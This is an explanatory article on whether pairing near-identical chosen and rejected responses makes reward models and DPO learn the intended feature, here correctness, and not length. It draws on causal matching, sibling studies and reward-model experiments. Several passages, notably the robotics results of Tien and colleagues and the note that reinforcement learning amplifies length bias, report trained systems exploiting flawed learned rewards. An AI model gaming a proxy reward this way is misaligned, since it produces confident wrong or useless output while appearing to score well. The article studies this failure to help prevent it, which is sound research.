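# Do matched near-duplicate pairs in preference data isolate the intended feature?

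## Preference pairs, shortcut features and matching

Language models learn much of their behaviour as assistants from comparisons. Once a model can predict text, its developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and train the model towards whatever the better responses have in common. But two responses usually differ in many ways at once. A correct answer may also be longer, more polite and better formatted than the other, and the mark does not record which of these properties led to the choice.

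One proposed remedy is to build each pair from two nearly identical responses, so that a model has little to learn from except the property the developers care about. Statisticians have used a similar method, called matching, since the 1940s. When they cannot run an experiment, they compare people who are similar in every relevant way except the treatment. Whether matching works for preference data depends first on how a model learns from a pair.

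### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). The label may come from a human annotator, another model acting as judge, or a mechanical check such as a comparison with an answer key. It shows which response was preferred, but not by how much or why.

Developers fit a reward model to such pairs and then use it in place of the annotators. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, and it assigns a single number to a prompt and response. The language model being trained generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high scores. Errors in the reward model's scoring therefore affect training on responses that no annotator saw.

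What connects scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 rule for analysing paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a reader prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

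$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by one point, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31; a lead of three points gives 0.95 and 0.05. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, and the case for matched pairs starts from there: a property that both responses share gives the model little to learn from.

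Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its inventors, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the usual reinforcement learning problem, in which the model seeks a high score but pays a penalty for straying from its starting point. The best solution to that problem has a known form, and one can solve it backwards for the score. The answer is $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the gap, and the loss becomes

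$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)},$$

with $s_w$ for the score of the chosen response and $s_l$ for that of the rejected one, both without the prompt term.

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. DPO is the Bradley–Terry loss with a different expression for the score, so it also uses no information about why a response won.

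### The right ranking for the wrong reason

Reward models trained on preference pairs can learn shortcuts. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reward models, defines shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that predict the label in the training data but do not fit the intended task. It lists length, formatting and confident phrasing among the common examples.

The example used from here on is a set of preference pairs whose prompts are questions with checkable answers. The intended feature, meaning the property the pairs should teach, is factual correctness, and the shortcut feature is length. Suppose the correct response is also the longer one in 90 of every 100 pairs. A reward model that only counts words would then agree with the labels on 90% of the pairs. It would also score about 90% on test pairs held back from the same source, because they contain the same correlation, so on accuracy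 alone it looks as if it can judge facts fairly well.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures length bias on grade school maths questions, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. Its standard is a sensible one to borrow. Wordiness alone should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect response to a correct one, but the model need not ignore length everywhere.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed in simulated robotics how badly a well-scoring reward can go wrong. In the three tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target (Reacher), feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Because each task had a known true reward, the researchers could generate trajectories of varying quality, by adding random actions to an expert controller, and label pairs of them without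 human raters. They fitted a small neural network to 52,326 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and tested it on 1,770 pairs from held-out trajectories. Then they trained one controller on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and counted how often each completed the task.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
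|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning had found the behaviour that the learned reward favoured, so the failures were not due to poor optimisation. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing controller than for the competent one. For itch scratching, the failing controller scored 16.6 under the learned reward and the competent one scored 10.3. Under the true reward, they scored −47 and 248 respectively.

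The feeding task shows the mechanism best. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. On those trajectories, the spoon's distance from the mouth rises and falls with the signed difference between their positions, so a reward based on either one ranks the pairs correctly. The network learned to use the signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the controller learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

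Tien and colleagues also removed irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds, from the reward network. In Reacher this helped a great deal, and the improvement was almost proportional to the number of inputs removed. It did not help in the feeding task, because the network had learned the wrong interpretation of a relevant variable. Matched pairs are limited in the same way, since they can hold irrelevant features constant but cannot by themselves show which of two interpretations of a relevant feature is correct.

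These were small networks with a few hand-picked inputs, unlike a language model pretrained on a large part of the internet. But the problem with test accuracy does not depend on model size. If the test pairs share the training pairs' correlations, test accuracy cannot reveal that a model relies on them. In the robot experiments, some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse by finding cases where the shortcut and the intended feature differ. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of this in language models, where training greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

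### Matching, by way of smoking

Medical researchers have long had to deal with causes that occur together. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) uses the example of smoking and life expectancy. Smoking is the treatment, whose effect a researcher wants to know, and length of life is the outcome. Every person has two potential outcomes, the age they would reach as a smoker and the age they would reach as a non-smoker, and nobody can observe both. Comparing smokers with non-smokers instead gives a misleading estimate if there is a confounder, a variable such as occupation that affects both who smokes and how long people live.

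In an invented town, half the people are miners and half are clerks. Miners live to 70 if they don't smoke and to 65 if they do, while clerks live to 80 and 75, so smoking shortens life by five years in both jobs. But 80% of the miners smoke, compared with only 20% of the clerks. The average smoker therefore lives to 67 and the average non-smoker to 78, a gap of eleven years, six of which are due to the difference in jobs. Matching each smoker with a non-smoker in the same job removes those six years and leaves the five that are due to smoking.

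After such matching, the two groups contain the same share of miners. Statisticians call this balance, meaning that a variable has the same distribution in the groups being compared. Balance requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person appears both with and without the treatment. If every miner smoked, there would be no nonsmoking miner to match with a smoking one, and the effect of smoking could not be separated from the effect of coal dust. In her review *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, Stuart (2010) gives the example of adolescents who are heavy drug users. If all of them also drink heavily, the data cannot be used to tell which habit did the harm.

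There remains a condition that the data cannot check. Suppose that smokers also drink more than non-smokers in the same job, and that the researcher has no record of drinking. The matched difference then mixes the two effects, and perfect balance on occupation gives no warning. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, put the two requirements together under the name of strong ignorability. With $T$ for the treatment, $C$ for the variables on record, and $O_1$ and $O_0$ for the outcomes with and without treatment, it reads

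$$(O_1, O_0) \perp T \mid C \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 < P(T = 1 \mid C) < 1.$$

The left half rules out unmeasured confounders. Among people with the same recorded variables, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. The right half is overlap. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if both hold, the average difference within matched pairs is an unbiased estimate of the average effect of the treatment. A randomised experiment secures the left half by design, for both recorded and unrecorded variables, but researchers who use matching have to assume it. Stuart points out that this assumption is somewhat milder than it sounds, because matching on recorded variables also controls for unrecorded ones to the extent that the two correlate.

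Exact matches are hard to find when there are several variables to match on. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on all six of its variables. Rosenbaum and Rubin addressed this problem with the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded variables. Two people with the same score may differ in job, age and much else, but these differences even out across many pairs, so the groups are balanced even though individual pairs are not. In preference data, a difference in length between two responses does no harm if other pairs differ as much in the opposite direction. But a dataset of very close pairs can still be unbalanced if the small differences are all in the same direction.

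### Pairing each good response with its nearest bad neighbour

In preference data, correctness is the treatment, the preference label is the outcome, and length is a confounder because it correlates with correctness and also influences the preference. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the assumptions more formally and divide them slightly differently. They reserve the term "confounding" for the influence of the people who score the responses. For example, medical experts ask questions that draw responses full of jargon, and they also prefer such responses. They treat correlated text features as a matter of overlap, which in their version requires every combination of features to have some chance of appearing. In the running example, the data must include short correct responses and long wrong ones, because if correctness and length always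 occur together, no number of pairs can separate their effects.

The proposal is to bring them apart by choosing the pairs. It needs a measure of likeness between texts, and the usual candidate is an embedding, a vector of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. For a prompt $x$ with a pool of good responses and a pool $B(x)$ of bad ones, nearest-neighbour pairing gives each good response $y^+$ the partner

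$$y^- = \arg\min_{y \in B(x)} d\big(e(y^+), e(y)\big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $d$ a distance. Take a question about how long a train journey lasts. The good response works through the subtraction in 120 words and gets it right. One bad response is a bare wrong figure; another takes 118 words over the same working and slips when it carries the hour. Random pairing may set the good response against the bare figure, and then correctness and length change together. Nearest-neighbour pairing should pick the response with the slip, and very little besides correctness is left to tell the two apart.

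The analogy with medicine is inexact because nearest-neighbour pairing uses the outcome to form pairs, joining responses with opposite labels. A medical researcher pairs treated people with untreated people and looks at the outcome afterwards, and Stuart insists that outcomes must play no part in the matching. In the running example, using the outcome is harmless as long as the label comes from an answer key, because the responses labelled good are then the correct ones. If the labels instead record how much annotators liked each response overall, some responses labelled good will be long, pleasant and wrong, and pairing them with similar responses doesn't correct that.

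Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, offer some support for matching. They start from the idea that a useful pair has many differences worth learning and few irrelevant ones. They measure the total difference between two responses by the number of word-level edits and the gap in the probability that the model assigns to them. Across the models they trained, datasets with smaller edit distances tended to give larger gains on a chat benchmark (a correlation of −0.51). The ratio of the reward model's estimate of the quality gap to the total difference predicted the gains a little better (0.59).

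Huang and Goyal also compared the differences within the training pairs with the changes in the model's output after training. The two distributions looked much alike, both for relevant features such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone. Models picked up differences roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the data. So models learn the unintended differences that remain after matching, either alongside the intended one or instead of it. Suppose the correct response in every matched pair is six words longer because correct working takes one more step. Choosing the longer response, which ranked 90 of 100 pairs correctly before matching, now ranks all 100 correctly. Matching has made length a more reliable shortcut, even though the differences in length are now tiny.

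Selecting for closeness can also remove useful differences along with stray ones. Huang and Goyal tried choosing pairs by smallest distance alone, ignoring the quality gap. Before training, their Llama 2 model had a length-corrected win rate of 12.6% on the benchmark. Training on pairs chosen by the full ratio raised this to 22.4%, but training on pairs chosen for closeness alone raised it to only 14.8%. They attribute the smaller gain to the loss of useful differences. The result is only indirect evidence about the proposal, because the distances were not embedding distances and a general chat benchmark does not measure which feature a model has learned.

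No published experiment seems to have paired good and bad responses by embedding distance and then tested which feature the model learned from them. The evidence is indirect, and the closest test is discouraging. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorted the pairs in a public dialogue dataset by how similar their two responses were in embedding space, then trained models with DPO on either the more similar or the less similar half. Models trained on the more similar half were worse at separating chosen from rejected responses in a test set. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because when GPT-4 rejudged a sample of the pairs, it disagreed with the original annotators more often on the similar ones. This problem matters more for pairs labelled by taste than for pairs labelled by an answer key, since it is harder to say which of two nearly identical replies is nicer than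 which of two nearly identical sums is right.

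## What a reward model can learn from a matched pair

A reward model trained on matched pairs may go wrong even if every pair is labelled correctly. Statisticians designed matching to estimate the effect of one treatment, but a reward model has to score any response to any prompt.

### The terms of matching, translated

| Term | Smoking study | Matched preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person | A response to a prompt |
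| Treatment | Smoking | The intended feature, here a correct answer |
| Covariates | Job, age, drinking | Everything else in the response, such as length, tone and layout, and the prompt |
| Outcome | Age at death | The preference label |
| Matched pair | A smoker and a non-smoker in the same job | A correct and an incorrect response, alike in length, tone and layout |
| Result | Years of life lost to smoking | A score for every possible response |

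The comparison in the outcome row is imperfect. Each person in the smoking study has an age at death regardless of who they are paired with, but a response has no label of its own. Each pair has one label, which records only which response was preferred. The Bradley–Terry model handles this by assuming that each response has a score that doesn't depend on which response it is compared with.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead treat the labeller as the patient, and the prompt and both responses together as the treatment. Each labeller then has a potential label for every such combination, much as a patient has a potential outcome for every arm of a drug trial, though there are too many combinations to test them all. To find the effect of one feature, they take the probability that a response with the feature is preferred to an otherwise equal response without it, and average it over all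 settings of the other features. A perfectly matched dataset would allow a direct estimate of this average.

The last row is the main problem. If the correct response wins every matched pair, the researcher knows how correctness affects winning. But the pairs don't show how a correct response compares with a wrong one that is 200 words longer and much friendlier. A researcher who studies smoking can ignore the corresponding question because they aren't trying to measure how mining affects life expectancy. A reward model, however, needs sensible weights on the covariates too, because reinforcement learning will produce long, friendly, wrong responses if they score well.

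### What one pair does to the weights

The effect of a pair is easiest to see when the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \varphi(x,y)$. Here $\varphi$ is a list of features of the response, such as correctness and length, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Write $d = \varphi(x,y_w) - \varphi(x,y_l)$ for the pair difference. The Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(w \cdot d)$, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

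$$w + \eta\,\sigma(-w \cdot d)\,d.$$

The factor $\sigma(-w \cdot d)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking, so pairs that it ranks badly move the weights most. The direction of the step is always $d$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, so the choice of pairs determines which distinctions the model can learn. DPO behaves the same way if the language model's log-probabilities are linear in the features. In that case, the weights measure how far the model has moved from its frozen starting copy (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, *Selective Tie Learning*, 2026).

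What happens to a feature's weight depends on how the feature differs within the pairs. Suppose first that it never does, because both responses in every pair have the same number of bullet points. That component of $d$ is always zero, and no step changes the weight. If the reward model gave extra credit for bullet points before training, it gives the same credit afterwards. Under DPO, the language model keeps whatever habit it had. Exact matching stops the pairs from teaching a bias, but it cannot remove one that pretraining left behind, which is one reason to add tied pairs. (In a real network the features share parameters, so the weight may drift as the model learns other things. The pairs just don't control where it goes.)

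Suppose the feature differs in both directions equally often, whatever the size of the intended difference. For example, suppose correctness always differs by 1, and the correct response is one unit longer in half the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. Both features start with a weight of 1. When the correct response is longer, it leads by 2 points, and the pair pushes the length weight up with a strength of 0.12. When it is shorter, the two scores are equal, and the pair pushes the length weight down with a strength of 0.50. The average push is −0.19, so the length weight falls until the pushes cancel, which happens at zero. Evenly varied differences in a shortcut feature are therefore better than no differences, because they remove an existing bias.

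If the feature is higher on average in the chosen responses, its weight grows. For example, when correct responses are longer on average by the same amount at every level of the intended difference, training pushes the weight on length up from zero. Moya and colleagues stress that collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help, because the imbalance comes from the source rather than the sample size.

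Moya and colleagues also describe a less obvious way for a model to learn a shortcut, in which the shortcut difference averages zero but varies with the intended difference. Suppose that in half the pairs, the clear ones, the correct response is much better (1.5) and one unit longer. In the other half, the close ones, it is only slightly better (0.5) and one unit shorter. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on length, the close pairs lower the length weight with a strength of 0.38, while the clear pairs raise it with a strength of 0.18. The length weight therefore turns negative, and the model learns to favour short responses. Comparing only the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses would not reveal the problem.

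### Small differences are not enough

The train-journey pair from the first section shows what happens when the correct response is also the longer one in every pair. The correct response had 120 words and the wrong one had 118. If we measure length in units of 20 words, the two responses differ by 1 in correctness and by 0.1 in length. We assume that every pair in the dataset has these same differences.

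If the weights start at zero, each training step adds a multiple of (1, 0.1) to them, so their ratio stays at 1 to 0.1 however long training goes on. Suppose the model then compares two new responses. One leads by 0.5 on correctness because it gets one more of two sub-questions right, and the other is 200 words (10 units) longer. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the better response gains 0.5 points for correctness and the longer one gains 1 point for length, so the worse response wins. The model still ranks every matched pair correctly, including any that the developers kept back for testing.

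The pairs can't be used to distinguish this reward from a good one, because weights of (3, 0.3), (3.03, 0) and (0, 30.3) all give the correct response a lead of 3.03 points and so have the same loss. Which weights training reaches depends only on the starting point and the optimiser. If pretraining had left a weight of 0.5 on length, the same training that moved the weights from zero to (3, 0.3) would have moved them to about (3, 0.8).

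The result also depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. Suppose its internal representation triples every difference in length. The gradient on the length weight triples, and that weight then multiplies an input three times as large, so length counts nine times as much. Twenty extra words would then be worth 0.9 of a correct answer, and a two-word difference that no reader would notice could still produce a strong preference for length.

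Whether matching helps therefore depends on how it changes the ratio. Suppose randomly paired responses differ by (1, 1) in correctness, the intended feature, and length, the shortcut, which gives the two features equal weight. If a matching method reduces the differences to (0.8, 0.1), correctness gets eight times the weight of length. Another method might produce (0.2, 0.8), perhaps by pairing responses that make nearly the same claims at different lengths. These pairs are closer than the random ones on both features, but length now gets four times the weight of correctness. Matching helps only if it shrinks the shortcut difference by a larger factor than the intended one, and whether matching by embedding distance does that depends on what the embedding encodes.

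Real data are less uniform than this, and pairs in which the features favor different responses can correct the weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such pairs matter, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, in which the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward model was a small network on top of a language model's embeddings, and it was trained on only the texts and the labels.

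On new pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only slightly as the correlation rose, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain this by counting the pairs in which the two features favour different responses, since those pairs reveal the features' relative weights. If the differences follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half the data at a correlation of 0 and about 14% at 0.9. A matched dataset where every difference is (1, 0.1) has no such pairs. The full UltraFeedback dataset has a correlation of 0.63, so ordinary data has this problem too.

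### The same problem in studies of siblings

Epidemiologists encountered the ratio problem in sibling studies, long before anyone trained reward models. These studies compare a sibling who had some exposure, such as a drug their mother took during pregnancy, with one who did not. This removes the influence of the genes and upbringing the siblings share, because shared factors cannot explain a difference between them.

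*Sibling comparison designs* (Frisell, Öberg and colleagues, 2012) showed that comparing siblings can give a more biased estimate than comparing strangers. For some years researchers had assumed otherwise, because they thought comparing siblings removes the shared confounders and adds no bias. But confounders that siblings do not share bias the comparison within pairs more than the comparison between strangers. If siblings resemble each other less on the confounders than on the exposure, the paired estimate is always the more biased of the two.

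For example, suppose siblings share 80% of the variance in the exposure, and an unshared confounder is correlated with the remaining 20%. Comparing siblings removes 80% of the variation in the exposure but none of the variation in the confounder, so the bias per unit of exposure becomes five times as large. This is the same failure as going from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0.8), with the exposure in place of correctness.

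Economists have had the same argument about schooling. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home, so several studies estimated the value of a year of school by comparing the wages of twins who left at different ages. But something must have made one twin stay on. Bound and Solon (1998), in *Double Trouble*, pointed to birth weight, which correlates with differences between twins in both schooling and IQ, and concluded that twin estimates are open to the same kind of bias as ordinary estimates. If one can assume that the bias is upward, a twin estimate may still help to lower the upper bound on the value of schooling. For preference pairs, the equivalent worry is why one of two nearly identical responses is correct. If it is correct because of an extra line of checking, the pairs also reward visible checking.

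Measurement error also biases comparisons within pairs more than comparisons between strangers, as Frisell and colleagues showed too. In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) simulated sibling studies in which the exposure had a true effect of 0.3 and there was no confounding, then added random error to the measured exposure. In a linear model, if 80% of the measured variance is real, comparing strangers gives an estimate of 0.24. Among siblings whose measured exposures correlate at 0.6, the same error reduces the estimate to 0.15. In the most extreme of the main simulations, only 60% of the variance was real and the measured correlation was again 0.6. The siblings' true exposures were then identical, so every measured difference between them was error and the estimated effect was zero.

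This is a plausible explanation for the labelling trouble in the embedding experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. The closer two responses are in real quality, the more of the recorded difference between them comes from mistakes. A weaker result is also easy to overinterpret. In the simulations with 2,000 sibling pairs, 70% real variance and a correlation of 0.4, about 90% of the samples gave statistically significant evidence of family confounding even though there was none. Likewise, if a reward model learns less about correctness from matched pairs than from random ones, this does not prove that shortcuts produced the rest of what it learned from the random pairs, because noisier labels in the matched pairs would have the same effect.

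Sibling studies are also limited because they use only pairs whose exposures differ. Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg (2025), in *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison*, note that the estimate may not apply to families in which both siblings had the exposure or neither did. Matched preference data have a similar gap, because a question that the language model always or never answers correctly supplies no pair. Kristensen and colleagues also explain that when one sibling's exposure affects the other's outcome, the estimate describes a strange policy under which siblings always receive opposite exposures. Preference labels have this kind of dependence by construction, since one response can win only if the other loses.

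### The prompt as an exact match

In almost all preference data, the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they match exactly on every feature of the prompt alone. This helps causal inference because an easy question cannot make one response look better than the other. It also means that a reward model cannot learn anything about those features from the pairs.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied in *Poolwise* how this affects developers who use reward models to pick training data. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but can change which responses are in the highest-scoring 30% across many prompts.

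For three open reward models trained only on pairwise preferences, subtracting from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These unconstrained offsets therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good responses, even though the pairwise loss did not train the models to learn it. A weight that the pairs do not constrain is thus not necessarily bad. But on one dataset, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that also learned the average rating for each prompt selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley–Terry model of the same size.

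The more worrying possibility is that a reward model ranks two responses without using the prompt. Whether a response answers the question depends on both the prompt and the response, and it can differ within a pair. But a given pair of responses normally appears with only one prompt, so a model can often fit the label from the responses alone.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested for this by swapping prompts. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on standard benchmarks, and two datasets from its training. For each pair of responses, they recorded the gap between the two scores, then replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps remained centred on their original values, so a response that won under its own prompt tended to win by about as much under a prompt it did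 not answer.

Mao and colleagues then split each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. To find the prompt-free part for two responses, they compute the gap under many prompts and find the constant that, when subtracted from every gap, makes each response's average chance of winning one half. Their training method starts with the pairs whose prompt-free gap is small and leaves the rest for later. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known rankings, to compare this method with ordinary training.

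| Training data | Reward model | Ordinary training | Prompt-free gap taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer in 80% of pairs | 1 billion parameters | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Extra pairs with a length instruction and a reversed label | 1 billion parameters | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 pairs from a general collection | 8 billion parameters | 72% | 82% |

The middle row is the most instructive. For half of the original pairs, Mao and colleagues added a copy whose prompt also asked for the longest or the shortest possible response, whichever made the formerly rejected response the better one. A model that used the prompts could have fitted both versions. The model trained the ordinary way scored 5.6 points below one that had seen only the original pairs (52.0%), because it learned the simple length rule from the copies and applied it everywhere. The benchmark gains are weaker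 evidence than the prompt swap, since RewardBench does not measure use of the prompt separately.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, also found that deleting the problem statement hardly changed reward models' scores for worked solutions, while changing the solution's numbers or disrupting its reasoning changed them a lot. Newer models still have difficulty when only the prompt can determine the ranking. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs responses in different styles with prompts that call for one of them, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the pairwise models in the Poolwise study, ranked 70% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

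The experience with prompts is a reason to be cautious about matching on everything except correctness. Holding a variable constant within pairs keeps it from distorting the comparison, but also gives the model no training in using that variable. Developers may want this for length, but they are less likely to want it for tone, since a good response to a bereaved person should differ in tone from one to a programmer.

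### What the causal account requires

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formally state three conditions that a reward model needs to predict preferences between texts it has never seen. The recorded label must be the one the labeller would give to the texts shown (consistency), and the labeller's preferences must not affect which texts they receive (unconfoundedness). The third condition, overlap, would require the data to cover every combination of prompt and responses. No natural-language dataset comes close to this, so they apply overlap to features instead, which requires the further assumption that a list of features captures everything in the texts that affects the reward.

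Strict matching deliberately violates the overlap assumption. If both responses always have the same length, no pair contains a short response and a long one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and a linear reward model can extrapolate to combinations absent from the data. But those predictions depend on the assumed linearity and cannot be checked against the data.

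Matching the responses also doesn't remove confounding by the labeller, as with the medical experts who ask for jargon and like it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with HH-RLHF, a dataset with one part labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They used a version in which every pair also has a synthetic label for the other objective, so they could control how often labellers with each objective saw prompts from the matching part. They trained reward models on 30,000 examples at each setting, gave the models each labeller's objective, and tested them on both the usual and the unusual combinations of objective and prompt.

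| Share of training examples in which prompt and objective go together | Simple model, usual combinations | Simple model, unusual combinations | Adversarial model, unusual combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

As prompt and objective became harder to separate, the simple model improved on the combinations it had seen and got worse on those it had not. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and its training penalised internal representations that let a second network recover the labeller's objective. This design helped while the data still included some unusual combinations. Without them, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the simple one, because no training method can make up for comparisons missing from the data.

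Both responses in a pair share a labeller as well as a prompt, so choosing more similar responses would barely change these figures. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do favour pairs that differ in a single feature, because these show directly what that feature contributes. But they also require such pairs to be balanced across the groups of people who judge them, which nearest-neighbour pairing does not ensure by itself.

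## Choosing a distance: what text embeddings hold constant

Nearest-neighbour pairing matches each good response with the closest bad one, so the pairs depend on how the builder measures closeness. "The journey takes 3 hours 20 minutes" and "The journey takes 4 hours 20 minutes" differ by one character, but at most one is right. "You'll be on the train for three hours and twenty minutes" makes the same claim as the first sentence in almost entirely different words. To teach factual correctness, a builder wants a distance that puts the first two sentences close together and the third far from both, whereas someone building a fact-checker would want the first and third close together and the second far from both.

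### Six ways to measure closeness

| Distance | What it compares | Differences that increase it | Differences it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | The insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other | Wording, order, length | A single changed digit that makes the answer wrong |
| Topic proportions | The share of each text that a statistical model assigns to topics such as travel or arithmetic | Subject matter | Length, tone, correctness |
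| Word counts | How often each word occurs | Vocabulary, including names and numbers | Word order, and often length |
| Sentence embedding | Vectors from a language model | Subject, wording, style | A changed name or number, or an added "not" |
| Reward model's hidden states | The vectors from which the reward model computes its scores | Whatever the reward model already represents strongly | Whatever it represents weakly |
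| Propensity score | The estimated chance that each response is correct, given features such as length and tone | Features that predict correctness | Any other difference, however obvious |

Builders of matched pairs usually compare word counts and embeddings by cosine distance, which depends on the directions of two vectors, not their size. If a response's text is duplicated, every word count doubles but the vector's direction stays the same, so the cosine distance between the original and the doubled version is zero. Cosine distance on word counts therefore does not by itself control for length. Cosine distance on embeddings may still reflect length if the language model encodes length in the vector's direction.

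The hidden states have a closer connection to training. If the score is $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $w$ the weights of the final layer, then

$$|r_1 - r_2| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert .$$

Close neighbours therefore have nearly equal scores, and the reward model cannot yet rank a close pair with opposite labels. This distance also gives the most weight to the features that the network represents most strongly, which are those it would most easily learn as shortcuts. Unfortunately, it also gives heavy weight to correctness if the network represents correctness strongly. The hidden states change during training, so pairs that were close at the start may not stay close.

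Pairing on a propensity score may not produce near-duplicates, since a short, formal response and a long, chatty one may have the same estimated chance of being correct. The builder also has to choose the features carefully, because a good enough model given the whole response can predict whether the answer is right, and its estimates then approach 0 or 1.

### Evidence from news articles and medical notes

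Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019), in *Matching with Text Data*, tested 130 matching methods by combining 26 representations of a text with five distances. They used each method to pair articles from a set of 1,796 from Fox News and 1,565 from CNN. The results varied widely. Thirteen methods found no pairs, and the other 117 produced 30,647 different pairs, of which 23,737 came from a single method. About 450 people then rated a sample of 505 pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (about exactly the same event).

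Cosine distance on word counts did best. One version found 582 pairs with an estimated average rating of 7.06, while the best method using Word2Vec, an embedding technique from 2013, reached 6.37. Some methods sorted topic proportions into bins and paired only articles that fell in the same bin for every topic. With ten topics and two bins, this produced 1,605 pairs with an average rating of 1.41. Using 30 topics and three bins raised the average to 5.69 but left only 50 pairs.

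Word counts had an advantage here because names such as "AirAsia" identify a news event. Two responses to the same prompt already share their subject, so the ranking is weak evidence of which distance would keep their length or tone constant. The test is more useful than the ranking to someone building pairs. Mozer and colleagues advise researchers to run their own evaluations, especially when matching on something other than content, such as style or tone.

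They also applied text matching to a medical question: whether an ultrasound scan of the heart helps patients with sepsis survive. Their data covered 2,401 patients in intensive care. Nurses' admission notes mentioned Lasix, a drug for heart failure, for 10% of patients who later had the scan and 28% of those who did not. Matching on a propensity score estimated from the numerical records reduced this gap only slightly. Using the notes to choose among patients with similar scores reduced it much more.

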